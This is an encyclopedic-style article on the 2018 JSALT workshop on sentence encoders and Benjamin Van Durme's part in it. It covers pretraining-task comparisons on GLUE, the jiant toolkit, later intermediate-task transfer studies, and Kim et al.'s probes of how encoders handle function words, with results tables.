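# Benjamin Van Durme and the 2018 JSALT workshop on sentence representations

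## The workshop, its question and Van Durme's part in it

In the summer of 2018, about twenty researchers and students spent six weeks at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore working on the natural language processing problem of how to train a neural network to represent the meaning of sentences so that many other programs can use the result. They were one team at the Frederick Jelinek Memorial Summer Workshop on Speech and Language Technologies (JSALT). The team included Samuel Bowman of New York University, Ellie Pavlick of Brown University and Google, and Benjamin Van Durme of Johns Hopkins.

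Van Durme co-authored the three main papers that followed in 2019. *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* (Wang, Hula et al., 2019) compared tasks that researchers might first train such a network on. *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension* (Kim, Patel et al., 2019) tested what the trained networks learn about function words, the small words such as "not", "but" and "below" that mainly relate other words to each other. *What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia et al., 2019) measured what information the vector for each word holds.

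### What a sentence encoder is for

A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), usually one per word. Each vector depends on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" gets different vectors in "they sat on the river bank" and "the bank refused the loan". A second network, the task model, turns these vectors into the output someone wants, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review.

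Reusable encoders were attractive largely because they could reduce the cost of labeling data. In a 2019 talk, *Task-Independent Sentence Understanding Models*, Bowman gave the example of an engineer who has to sort customer service tickets for a new business but has no labeled tickets to learn from. The standard approach was to pay people to label between 10,000 and a million examples at 5 to 50 cents each, for a total of $500 to $500,000. Bowman expected that an effective encoder would allow comparable performance with roughly 1 to 10 percent of the data, because the encoder would already contain general knowledge of English and the labeled tickets would only need to define the categories.

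An encoder has to get that knowledge from a first round of training on a pretraining task, where "task" means a dataset together with a training objective. Researchers then evaluate the encoder on a target task. By 2018 they had tried pretraining on translation, image captions, next-sentence prediction and much else. In *Learning General Purpose Distributed Sentence Representations via Large Scale Multi-task Learning*, Subramanian, Trischler and colleagues (2018) saw no clear consensus on which objective was best.

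Language modeling, which means learning to predict words from the words around or before them, had just pulled ahead of the other candidates. After "she poured the tea into the", for example, a good model gives "cup" a high probability. The task needs no human labels, so the training text is nearly unlimited. ELMo, which came out in early 2018, combines the internal states of two language models, one running forward through the sentence and one backward, into a vector for each word. BERT, which Google released that October, trains on sentences with some words blanked out ("she ___ the tea into the cup") and uses the context on both sides at once. The six-week workshop had ended by then, so the BERT results in the three papers come from follow-up work.

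People normally froze ELMo but fine-tuned BERT. Someone building a film-review classifier with ELMo would train a new task model on its vectors and leave ELMo's own weights unchanged, apart from a few numbers that set how much each layer counts. With BERT, training on the film reviews also changed the encoder's own weights. This difference affects what an experiment can show, because whatever a frozen encoder contributes was there before training on the target task began.

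Natural language inference, or NLI, is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral toward it. Bowman's talk gives an example from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs drawn from several genres. The first sentence is "The Old One always comforted Ca'daan, except today" and the second is "Ca'daan knew the Old One very well". The right answer is "neutral", since the second sentence is likely but does not follow from the first. GLUE is a benchmark that averages scores on nine English sentence-understanding tasks, including NLI. Another task is judging whether a string of words such as "The gardener planted roses in the garden" is acceptable English. GLUE's training sets range from 634 examples to about 393,000 for MNLI, and the test answers are private.

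In *GLUE*, Bowman, Wang and colleagues presented the benchmark as a replacement for an older test suite that focused heavily on sentiment and accepted only encoders that represent a whole sentence as a single vector. They acknowledged that GLUE covers only English, leaves out text generation, and may reward a model for absorbing the biases of the people who wrote the data.

A GLUE score measures how useful an encoder is but shows very little about what information the encoder captures. To study that, researchers use probes, which are small classifiers trained on an encoder's output to test whether some piece of information can be read from it. For example, researchers could give a probe the vectors for "Mary" and "pushed" from the sentence "Mary pushed John" and train it to predict whether Mary is doing the pushing. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the information was recoverable from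 the vectors. It may also have been recoverable from the words alone, so every probing result needs a baseline for comparison.

### Six weeks in Baltimore

JSALT continues a series of summer workshops that, according to NAACL, the North American association for computational linguistics, Johns Hopkins has run since 1995. Selection for 2018 began the previous autumn, when the university asked for one-page proposals by October 9 in its call, *2018 Jelinek Summer Workshop on Speech and Language Technology* (2017). A panel screened the proposals within days, and the authors it selected met in Baltimore in November to revise them and choose two or three topics with the other participants. The workshop was tentatively scheduled for June 25 to August 3. Each team mixed senior people from universities, industry and government with graduate students and a few undergraduates, who attended a two-week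 summer school first.

The team posted its research proposal on its JSALT web page, *The Sentence Representation Learning Team*. It planned to improve how neural networks represent sentence meaning, using one shared encoder with ten lightweight task models on top. It expected to explore new methods of learning without labels, new ways of training on several tasks together, and "linguistically sophisticated error analysis". It took its baselines and metrics from GLUE.

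That is a plan for building better encoders, but the published work is mostly controlled comparison and diagnosis. By 2019 Bowman was describing the workshop's question as which pretraining tasks suit which target tasks, and why. The follow-up work differed by site. The New York group compared pretraining tasks, Google studied what large language models have learned, and Johns Hopkins and Brown studied function words, in a paper that won a best-paper award at the *SEM conference.

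The team had designated leaders, senior researchers, graduate and undergraduate researchers, and advisors. Researchers who write successful proposals typically lead JSALT teams. The first joint paper, *Looking for ELMo's Friends* (2018), was a forerunner of the Wang study. It lists Bowman and Pavlick first, then Edouard Grave of Facebook and Van Durme, then twelve others. The sixteen authors came from eight institutions, including Facebook, Google and IBM. Author order is weak evidence of who ran a project, though, and the 2019 version lists Alex Wang first and Bowman last.

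Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories paid for the workshop through unrestricted gifts to Johns Hopkins. Google also donated computing resources to this team, which needed them because the experiments of Wang and colleagues alone took more than 150 days of processing on graphics chips of the period.

### The shared encoder and its random twin

Comparing pretraining tasks fairly requires keeping everything else the same, so Wang et al. and Kim et al. used one architecture for all the encoders they pretrained themselves. This architecture has two stages and a shortcut.

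The first stage, borrowed from ELMo, is a small convolutional network that builds a vector $x_i$ for the $i$-th word from its letters. This vector ignores context, so "bank" gets the same one everywhere. Because the network works from letters, it can also handle words that never occurred in training.

The second stage is a two-layer, 1024-dimensional bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM is a network that processes a sequence one word at a time while keeping a running state, and "bidirectional" means that one copy runs left to right and another right to left. The top layer produces a second vector for each word, $h_i$, which does depend on the surrounding sentence. For language modeling, the teams instead trained separate forward and backward networks and joined their states afterward, because a bidirectional network has already processed the word it is supposed to predict.

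The shortcut is what engineers call a skip connection. It passes the context-free word vectors around the LSTM and straight to the task model, which thus receives the pair $[h_i; x_i]$ for every word. After pretraining, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a fresh task model for each target task. (In a further set of experiments Wang's group put the whole of ELMo in place of the first stage, and it also ran separate tests with BERT.)

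Both studies use a random encoder as their baseline, in which the LSTM is not pretrained and keeps its random starting weights. These weights scramble only $h_i$, while the skip connection passes $x_i$ through unchanged. A task model can therefore classify a film review as negative from the word vector for "dreadful", without any help from the LSTM. Wang and colleagues say that the skip connection makes this baseline especially strong, and that the result resembles a bag-of-words model, which uses the words of a sentence without regard to their order.

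Other parts of the design also help the random encoder. The word vectors come from ELMo, so even the "random" encoder benefits from some language-model pretraining. The task models have trainable layers, which for NLI include a mechanism that compares every word of one sentence with every word of the other. The random LSTM's output also varies with word order, so it encodes "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" differently, and a trained task model may be able to use that difference.

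So when a pretrained encoder beats the random one by a small margin, the margin measures what pretraining the LSTM added to good word vectors and a capable task model, not everything that pretraining does for language understanding. Tenney and colleagues were studying published encoders as they stood, so they did not use the shared architecture, but they built a comparable baseline by replacing all of ELMo's weights above the word layer with random ones.

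### jiant

The team wrote common software for these experiments called jiant, which stands for "jiant is an NLP toolkit". A user describes an experiment in a configuration file that specifies the encoder, any intermediate training tasks, the target tasks, and whether the encoder is frozen or fine-tuned. Training a probe on a frozen BERT takes three settings. The program then makes a separate copy of the encoder for each target task, so that training on one does not affect another.

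Work on the toolkit continued after the summer. By 2020, when Pruksachatkun, Yeres and colleagues described it in *jiant*, it covered more than 50 tasks, had over 30 contributors and served as the official baseline code for SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE. The same paper reports how well jiant reproduces other people's results. On one commonsense question set, it scored 72.2 against a published 72.1. In a transfer experiment, where BERT trains on MNLI before moving to a set of yes/no questions, the published score rose from 78.1 to 82.2, but jiant's rose only from 78.1 to 80.3, about half as much. Gains from intermediate training evidently depend on details of the setup.

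*jiant is an NLP toolkit* (Phang and Swanson, 2020) announced a redesigned version 2.0 in October 2020. The project's repository, nyu-mll's *jiant*, has carried a notice since October 17, 2021 that it is no longer actively maintained. Version 1 is available in a separate legacy repository, with instructions for reproducing the workshop papers.

### Van Durme's part

An author list does not show who did which part of the work. Van Durme's influence is easier to trace through the datasets and methods he had helped to create, which the three papers use repeatedly. The papers are about language understanding. None of them addresses AI safety, and his authorship is not evidence of any view about it.

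The most general of these methods is recasting. In a 2017 paper called *Inference Is Everything*, Aaron Steven White, Pushpendre Rastogi, Kevin Duh and Van Durme converted existing semantic datasets into NLI problems, so that a single kind of model could take all of the tests. The GLUE authors later did the same in that style with the Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. One of them goes "Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry". The original question is who "she" is. The recast version puts candidate answers into sentences of their own:

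| First sentence | Second sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry. | Joan was hungry. | entailment |
| Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry. | Jane was hungry. | not entailment |

A model that handles NLI can attempt pronoun puzzles recast as NLI without a new output format or any concept of "pronoun". The nine GLUE tasks that Wang and colleagues used include recast problems of this kind. Tenney and colleagues used White's group's version of a set of pronoun puzzles, which has equal numbers of right and wrong pairings.

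The Diverse Natural Language Inference Collection (2018), by Adam Poliak with Pavlick, Van Durme and others, extended the idea to 11 recast tasks, each aimed at a different aspect of meaning. Kim and colleagues released their nine function-word datasets, 3,544 examples in all, as part of that collection.

They also adopted an approach that Sheng Zhang, Van Durme and two colleagues had argued for in 2017, which was to ask people for graded judgments about inference instead of making them choose among three labels. Kim's annotators rated each pair from 1, a definite contradiction, to 5, a definite entailment. The finer scale was meant to keep borderline cases from adding noise to the data. The researchers then converted the ratings back into the usual categories, with 4 and 5 as entailment, 3 as neutral, and 1 and 2 as contradiction, so the encoders never had to predict a degree.

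Semantic proto-roles are the last of the borrowed resources. A traditional analysis of "Mary pushed John" labels Mary the agent and John the patient. Proto-role annotation instead records separate properties, such as whether Mary was aware of what she was doing, whether John changed state, and whether each of them still existed afterward. Van Durme co-wrote the papers behind both proto-role datasets that Tenney and colleagues used, one built on the Penn Treebank and the other on web text. DARPA, the US defense research agency, supported the work that he, Patrick Xia and Poliak did on the Tenney study.

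In their paper, Tenney's group, which included Poliak and Van Durme, also objected to tests like the recast ones. When a model has to judge a whole sentence, it pools the vectors of all the words, so a right answer doesn't show whether the information was in the vector for "Mary" or spread over the rest of the sentence. The group gave their probe only the vectors for the words in question, and offered this as a complement to the recast tests.

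## Which pretraining task works best: Wang et al. 2019

By the time of the workshop, language modeling looked like the best way to pretrain an encoder, but nobody had tested it fairly against the alternatives. The successful encoders differed in architecture and training text, so the pretraining task might not have been the reason for their success. Wang and colleagues kept the architecture and procedure the same and changed the pretraining task. They produced 53 encoders and evaluated each on the nine GLUE tasks, for 477 trained models in all.

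The candidates were mostly tasks that earlier researchers had proposed for this purpose:

| Pretraining task | What the network learns to do | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Language modeling | Predict words from the preceding or following ones | 4 million (Wikipedia) or 30 million (Billion Word Benchmark) |
| Translation | Turn English into German or Russian | 3.4 million or 3.2 million |
| SkipThought | Write out the sentence that comes next | 4 million |
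| Reddit | Decide whether a reply really followed a comment | 18 million |
| DisSent | Fill in a connective, as in "she was tired, ___ she kept working" | 311,000 |
| The nine GLUE tasks | Varies, e.g. natural language inference (MNLI) | 634 to 393,000 |

The group also pretrained on mixtures of these. It dropped other tasks early because encoders pretrained on them never beat an untrained one in trial runs, according to the study's preprint, *Looking for ELMo's Friends* (Bowman, Pavlick and colleagues, 2018). The dropped tasks included CCG supertagging (labeling each word with a detailed grammatical category) and two resources that Van Durme had helped build: the recast inference collection and the graded inference judgments.

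### Three designs

In the from-scratch design, the researchers pretrained the shared encoder on one task, froze it, and trained a new task model for each of the nine GLUE tasks. They scored each pretraining task by averaging the nine GLUE scores, and used the random encoder as the baseline.

In the ELMo design, the researchers tested whether a second task could add anything to language modeling. They stacked a new LSTM on the published ELMo, trained only the new layers on the second task, froze those as well, and ran the same GLUE evaluation. Language modeling couldn't be the second task because ELMo's vectors already contain information about the words the network would have to predict.

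In the BERT experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the whole published model on an intermediate task, gave it a new output layer, and fine-tuned it again on the target task. The intermediate training could therefore damage what BERT had learned in pretraining, which could not happen to ELMo because its weights were frozen. As a baseline, the researchers fine-tuned BERT directly on the target task.

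### From scratch, language modeling wins mostly on grammar

These are some of the from-scratch scores on GLUE's development data. CoLA involves judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, and STS involves rating how similar two sentences are in meaning.

| Pretraining | GLUE average | CoLA | STS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random encoder) | 68.2 | 16.9 | 82.2 |
| English–German translation | 68.1 | 16.7 | 82.7 |
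| Reddit | 68.2 | 15.9 | 82.6 |
| MNLI | 69.1 | 16.7 | 82.2 |
| Language modeling, Wikipedia | 70.1 | 30.8 | 79.7 |
| Language modeling, Billion Word | 70.4 | 30.7 | 81.1 |
| All tasks together | 70.4 | 33.2 | 79.9 |

Language modeling beats every other single task, but it scores only 2.2 points higher than the random encoder, whose LSTM gets no pretraining. Five runs of the random encoder with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.4. If the other encoders vary about as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of roughly 0.6. Language modeling's 2.2-point lead is then very unlikely to be due to chance, though MNLI's 0.9-point lead could well be.

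The amount of training data doesn't explain the result. The Wikipedia language model and the English–German translation model trained on similar numbers of examples but scored two points apart, and training on 18 million Reddit examples didn't raise the average score.

Most of the 2.2-point average gain from language modeling on the Billion Word Benchmark comes from one task, CoLA, which rises from 16.9 to 30.7. Since CoLA is one of nine tasks, that 13.8-point rise adds about 1.5 points to the average, or about 70 percent of the gain. It makes sense that CoLA would benefit, because a language model often gives a low probability to a string of words that isn't acceptable English. The other eight tasks rise by only about 0.7 points on average, and one of them, STS, falls.

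Which pretraining task works best depends heavily on the target task. Across all the encoders in the preprint, CoLA scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the GLUE average but −0.38 with STS scores. Someone who wanted to match similar sentences would have learned little from the overall ranking.

GLUE also comes with a diagnostic set of about 1,000 expert-written inference examples, sorted by the kind of knowledge they require. Bowman and colleagues reported scores for four categories: knowledge, word meaning, logic, and who did what to whom. The Billion Word encoder scored below the random encoder on all four. On logic, it scored 9.1 and the random encoder scored 12.5, where guessing gets about 0 and people get about 80 overall. These differences may be partly noise, but they are not evidence that the gain on GLUE reflects better reasoning.

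### The task that everyone failed

The averages depend on a correction for WNLI, the GLUE task made from pronoun puzzles recast as inference. WNLI has 634 training examples, and the puzzles come in near-identical pairs with opposite answers, so a network that memorizes one puzzle can easily get the other wrong. The random encoder scored 31.0 percent on the development data and the encoder pretrained on WNLI itself scored 11.3, while always giving the most common answer scores 56.3.

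The researchers therefore replaced every model's WNLI predictions with the most common answer, since anyone using these encoders could do the same. The correction is reasonable, but it changes the ranking. QNLI, the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, was the only pretraining task whose encoder reached 56.3 on WNLI with its own predictions. With the raw WNLI scores, QNLI would average 67.9 and beat MNLI at 66.9. Language modeling would still come first, at 69.4, but the mixture of all tasks would drop from a tie for first to 67.9.

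The group evaluated only a few encoders on GLUE's private test data, where the mixture did better than on the development data. It averaged 68.5, against 66.5 for language modeling alone. Part of the difference came from STS, whose test set includes kinds of text missing from its training set. This is the study's best evidence for multitask pretraining, though it comes from only one run of each encoder.

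### A second task helps ELMo a little and often harms BERT

An untrained LSTM on top of ELMo averaged 70.5. Pretraining that LSTM on MNLI or on English–German translation raised the average to 72.1, and the best mixture reached 72.4. English–Russian translation gave 70.4, slightly worse than the untrained LSTM. The two translation tasks were nearly the same size but differed by 1.7 points, so it is hard to generalize about translation as a second task.

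With BERT, the average was 78.8 without an intermediate task, 79.6 after MNLI and 73.9 after English–German translation. Only three of the single tasks raised the average: MNLI, STS and QQP, which involves judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Their gains ranged from 0.3 to 0.8 points, and the standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.5, so any of these gains could be due to chance. The 4.9-point loss after translation is much too large to be explained by the random seed.

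Wang and colleagues conjectured that the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what a network learned earlier. Training BERT to translate changes the weights it learned from language modeling, and the translation objective doesn't reward keeping the old ability. The ELMo results fit this explanation, because the same translation task helped when the underlying language model was frozen, so its weights could not change. They don't prove it, since the two designs also differ in architecture and training procedure.

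The test results gave little reason to add an intermediate task either. The group's best BERT model scored 77.3, while the published score for BERT Base, the 12-layer version, was 78.4 without any intermediate training. Nearly all of that gap comes from QNLI, where the group's model scored 81.0 and BERT Base scored 91.1, a difference that lowers the nine-task average by 1.1 points. GLUE's maintainers had re-released QNLI with a different split between training and test data, and the group used the original, so the comparison may not be fair.

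Wang et al. acknowledge two other limits. They did little tuning and mostly used common default settings, partly to avoid favoring whichever task they tuned on. A bad score may therefore mean that the settings were wrong for that task. This matters most for translation with BERT, where a lower learning rate might have done less damage. They also repeated only a few experiments, so most scores come from a single run.

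### What changed after the preprint

The 2018 preprint covered 17 tasks, 40 encoders and 360 trained models, but no BERT experiments. It already included the main findings from training from scratch, which were that language modeling was the best single pretraining task, the random encoder did surprisingly well, and different target tasks benefited from different pretraining.

Bowman and colleagues had blamed much of the trouble on freezing the encoder and suggested that frozen encoders might be near the limit of their performance. Fine-tuned BERT did score far higher than any of the frozen designs, though BERT is also a different network trained on different text. But the new experiments showed that fine-tuning had its own problem, because an extra task could now make the encoder worse. The preprint had also announced a new best score among comparable frozen encoders, 69.7 on the test set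 against 68.9 before. The abstract of the 2019 version omits that result and reports "modest gains" from multitask training.

### When does intermediate training help?

Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), three researchers at New York University, reported a more encouraging result in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*. They also fine-tuned BERT on a large labeled task before the target task, a method they called STILTs. With the 24-layer BERT, the GLUE test average rose from 80.4 to 81.8. For each target, they used whichever of four intermediate tasks did best on the development data, or none if none helped, so a harmful task could not lower the reported score.

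Here too, one target task accounts for most of the gain. The test score on RTE, an inference task with about 2,500 training examples, rose from 70.1 to 80.1, which contributes 1.1 of the 1.4 points. MNLI is the same kind of task with about 160 times as much data, so it is not very surprising that training on it helps with RTE. MNLI training lowered the 24-layer model's development score on CoLA from 62.1 to 59.8.

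Intermediate training also made BERT more reliable. The 24-layer version sometimes performs close to random guessing after training on a small dataset. With at most 5,000 training examples for sentiment classification, Phang and colleagues saw five such failures in 20 runs without intermediate training and one with it. Intermediate training can therefore raise the average over runs by reducing failures, even if the successful runs are no better.

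Two large studies followed in 2020. Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, tested 33 tasks with BERT Base in more than 3,000 combinations and concluded that transfer was more beneficial than people had thought. They measured the relative gain

$$g_{s \to t} = \frac{p_{s \to t} - p_t}{p_t}$$

where $p_t$ is the score on target $t$ without an intermediate task and $p_{s \to t}$ is the score after training on source task $s$. If a score goes from 50 to 60, for instance, the gain is 20 percent. When source and target were the same broad type of task, the gain averaged 5.4 percent with full training data and 47.0 percent when the target had only 1,000 examples.

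Those averages use the best source task for each target, picked after seeing the results. They show that a helpful task usually exists, which is compatible with Wang's group finding that most tasks in a given list don't help. To choose a source in advance, Vu and colleagues built a numerical profile of each task from the BERT weights that mattered most for it. Tasks with similar profiles tended to be good sources for each other, and the method often picked the best source.

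Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020), in *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, reported the failures as well. They crossed 11 intermediate tasks with 10 targets on RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, and ran everything three times. CosmosQA, a set of commonsense reading questions, raised the average target score by 2.6 points, while CCG supertagging lowered it by 9.9. The four experiments that used both MNLI and QQP show how far the results depend on the setup:

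| Study | Encoder | After MNLI | After QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues | BERT, 12 layers | +1.9 | −0.6 |
| Phang and colleagues | BERT, 24 layers | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | BERT | +0.8 | +0.3 to +0.8 |
| Pruksachatkun and colleagues | RoBERTa | +0.7 | −7.1 |

MNLI helps every time, by one to two points or slightly less. QQP ranges from mildly helpful to very harmful, partly because the average includes some RoBERTa runs that collapsed to chance level. The target tasks also differ, since the RoBERTa study mostly used SuperGLUE tasks.

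The RoBERTa study also gave the forgetting conjecture some support. The researchers tested each model on 25 probing tasks, including those that Kim's and Tenney's groups had built. Some of the probes that correlated most strongly with target performance resemble RoBERTa's original word-prediction training, such as detecting a word that has been replaced with a random one. Models that had lost this ability also did badly on the target tasks. Forgetting would produce this correlation, although the correlation alone doesn't prove that forgetting was the cause.

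It is less clear what models learn from the good intermediate tasks. Pruksachatkun and colleagues noticed that tasks requiring inference and commonsense reasoning tended to work best, although SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, lowered scores by 7.9 points. Chang and Lu (2021), in *Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works*, then improved results on a range of target tasks with the simple task of telling real text from fakes made with the language model GPT-2. This suggests that reasoning practice isn't the whole explanation.

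### From one extra task to dozens

Later researchers largely stopped looking for the one best extra task. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced Google's T5 model, put every task into the same format, with text as both input and output. It compared training objectives and methods on dozens of tasks and then scaled up the approach. Adding multitask training did not beat ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning.

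In *Muppet*, Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on up to 46 datasets at once before fine-tuning it on a target task. Training on only a few datasets made the model worse, but beyond roughly 15, results improved steadily as they added more. With the full set, the smaller RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 78.7 to 87.8 on RTE, but only from 87.6 to 88.1 on MNLI, which has plenty of its own training data.

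The training procedure mattered too. The workshop team had picked one task at random for each update of the weights. Aghajanyan and colleagues combined many tasks in every update, so that no single task could dominate it. They also divided each task's loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, by the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. Otherwise a task with thousands of possible words as outputs would outweigh a yes-or-no task. The small multitask gains in the 2019 study may therefore reflect the methods of the time as much as multitask training itself.

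Instruction tuning then removed the target-task training. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) fine-tuned a language model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 datasets, with each task written as an instruction in plain English. Without being given any examples, the model beat GPT-3, a larger model without this training, on 20 of 25 datasets from types of task it had not trained on. The gains depended on the number of datasets, the size of the model and the use of natural-language instructions. Language modeling was still the first stage, in line with Wang's results, and the labeled tasks now taught the model to follow instructions.

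Training on a single task still has mixed effects on others. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several large language models on one task in one language and tested them on other combinations of four tasks and 11 languages. The effect was positive on average but very uneven, with some combinations gaining from training on almost any other and some from hardly any. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

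*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) covers 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, such as sentiment analysis and translation. Fine-tuning on one task generally made the model worse at the other, and the loss tended to be larger when the two tasks relied on more of the same internal components. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning recovered part of the loss. This tests overwriting more directly than anything in the 2019 study. However, it measures the loss right after fine-tuning on the first task, whereas Wang's group went on to train BERT on the target task and still found a loss.

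### GLUE today

GLUE did not last long as a measure of progress. The best average score rose from 70.0 at its launch in 2018 to 83.9 in May 2019, compared with an estimated 87.1 for non-expert people. Models passed the human level soon afterward, so GLUE's makers released *SuperGLUE* that same year. The top SuperGLUE score leveled off at about 91 in 2022, according to the *GLUE & SuperGLUE* page of the tracking site CodeSOTA. Both leaderboards have had few new entries since, and developers of frontier models don't submit to them.

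This happens to many benchmarks. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues examined 60 language benchmarks and found that 29 could no longer reliably separate the best models. Older benchmarks were more likely to have this problem, and keeping the test answers private, as GLUE does, did little to prevent it. Some tests that came after GLUE are also falling out of use. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam on which several leading models score above 90, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026).

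## Do encoders understand function words: Kim et al. 2019

Wang and colleagues ranked pretraining tasks by their GLUE scores. Kim and colleagues used the same encoder design to study the narrower question of which pretraining tasks help an encoder represent function words. "The keys are on the box" and "the keys are under the box" differ only in a preposition, but that preposition determines where someone should look. Although function words are very common, researchers had given them little attention in earlier probing studies.

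Najoung Kim was then a doctoral student in cognitive science at Johns Hopkins. *Najoung Kim CV* (Kim 2024) lists Bowman and Pavlick as the workshop team's principal investigators. Van Durme sat on Kim's dissertation committee and had also written a paper with her on prepositional phrases.

### Nine sets of altered sentences

The researchers took sentences from existing datasets and altered them, usually by swapping or adding a function word. Four of the resulting test sets require judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, and five consist of NLI problems.

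| Test set | Typical alteration | Format | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wh-words | Swap "who", "where", "why" and so on | Acceptability | 584 |
| Articles | Turn every "the" into "a", or the reverse | Acceptability | 508 |
| Conjunctions | Swap "and", "but" and "or" | Acceptability | 456 |
| Sentence boundaries | Move the break between two sentences | Acceptability | 478 |
| Negation | Add "not", or use a word's opposite | Inference | 591 |
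| Prepositions | Swap "in", "under", "without" and so on | Inference | 358 |
| Quantifiers | Change "all", "some" or a number | Inference | 323 |
| Spatial words | Change "left", "close" and so on | Inference | 157 |
| Comparatives | Change "more", "bigger" and so on | Inference | 89 |

One unacceptable sentence in the conjunctions set is "Rooms very clean but smelled very fresh". Although it is grammatical enough for an informal review, "but" signals a contrast that isn't there. To reject the sentence, a reader has to understand both halves and how they relate.

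In one negation example, "This is a common problem" entails "This is not an uncommon issue we are facing". Changing the first sentence to "This is not a common problem" removes the entailment.

Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, judged every item. For the acceptability sets, the researchers kept an altered sentence only if most workers found it unnatural, and an unaltered one only if most found it natural. They then balanced the two kinds, so guessing scores 0.50. For the inference sets, they used the majority judgment as the label, even if they had expected a different one. They dropped any pair that even one worker thought made no sense.

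All three workers agreed on 63 percent of the conjunction examples but only 32 percent of the preposition examples. The study's human scores measure how often individual workers matched the majority label. Each worker's own vote counted toward that label, and an item needed at least two matching votes to stay in, so the human score can't fall below 0.67, however much the workers disagree. The published human scores exactly match those calculated from the rates of unanimous agreement. The paper calls BERT "superhuman" on two of the sets in the sense that BERT matched the majority label more often than a typical worker did.

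### Seven pretraining tasks and two kinds of probe

Five of the seven pretraining tasks had also appeared in Wang's study: language modeling, English–German translation, SkipThought, DisSent and MNLI. The sixth was CCG supertagging, which the workshop team had dropped from the GLUE comparison after poor trial runs. The seventh was matching 592,000 pairs of captions and images. The training sets ranged from 38,000 examples for CCG to 30 million for language modeling. The researchers also tested the untrained random encoder and the 12-layer BERT.

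For each acceptability set, they froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on its output. The classifier needs one vector for the whole sentence, so they combined the word vectors by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each position:

$$s_k = \max_i h_{i,k}$$

Here $h_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th number in the vector for word $i$, and $s_k$ is the $k$-th number in the sentence vector. For the boundary set, they computed a vector for each of the two sentences and joined them. Because each set had only about 400 training examples, they used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided each set into ten parts, trained on eight, tuned on one and tested on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested on every part once.

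For the inference sets, the researchers trained an NLI model on MNLI for each frozen encoder, then tested it on all five sets without further training. Its training data included none of the altered pairs, whereas each acceptability classifier was trained on hundreds of examples of the alteration it was tested on. The team had tried a similar approach for acceptability, training one general model on CoLA, but every encoder scored near chance.

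For the inference sets, the researchers used a version of BERT already fine-tuned on MNLI, and for each acceptability set they fine-tuned all of BERT's weights. BERT's scores can't be compared directly with those of the frozen encoders because the network, the pretraining and the way of training on the task all differed.

### The scores

These are the accuracies from the revised version of the paper, for the most informative encoders:

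| Test set | Random | Language modeling | CCG | NLI | BERT | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wh-words | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Articles | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Conjunctions | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Sentence boundaries | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Negation | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Prepositions | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
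| Quantifiers | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Spatial words | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Comparatives | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| All examples | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Language modeling has the best overall score among the frozen encoders, as it did on GLUE. But CCG does best on sentence boundaries, which makes sense because it trains a network on grammatical structure, and NLI does best on negation and conjunctions, which are both important in reasoning.

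Pretraining with SkipThought or image captions lowered the encoder's accuracy on spatial words to 0.40, from 0.54 for the random encoder. The researchers concluded that pretraining helps only if it teaches information that the later task needs, and that more data doesn't make up for the wrong pretraining task.

BERT's scores vary most. It reaches 0.97 on conjunctions but only 0.50 on wh-words, which is chance level. The team treated this as a clear weakness, since even the random encoder does slightly better. The fine-tuning may also have failed, because 400 examples is very few. Phang and colleagues had seen this happen with the larger BERT on small datasets. Testing a frozen BERT with the same classifier as the other encoders would have helped separate these explanations.

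### Language modeling's lead comes from the acceptability sets

The "all examples" row gives each test set a weight proportional to its size, so negation counts more than six times as much as comparatives. That is a reasonable choice, but nothing about language makes negation six times as important. These averages, calculated from the paper's table, count every set equally:

| Average | Random | Language modeling | CCG | NLI | BERT |
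|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine sets | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Four acceptability sets | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
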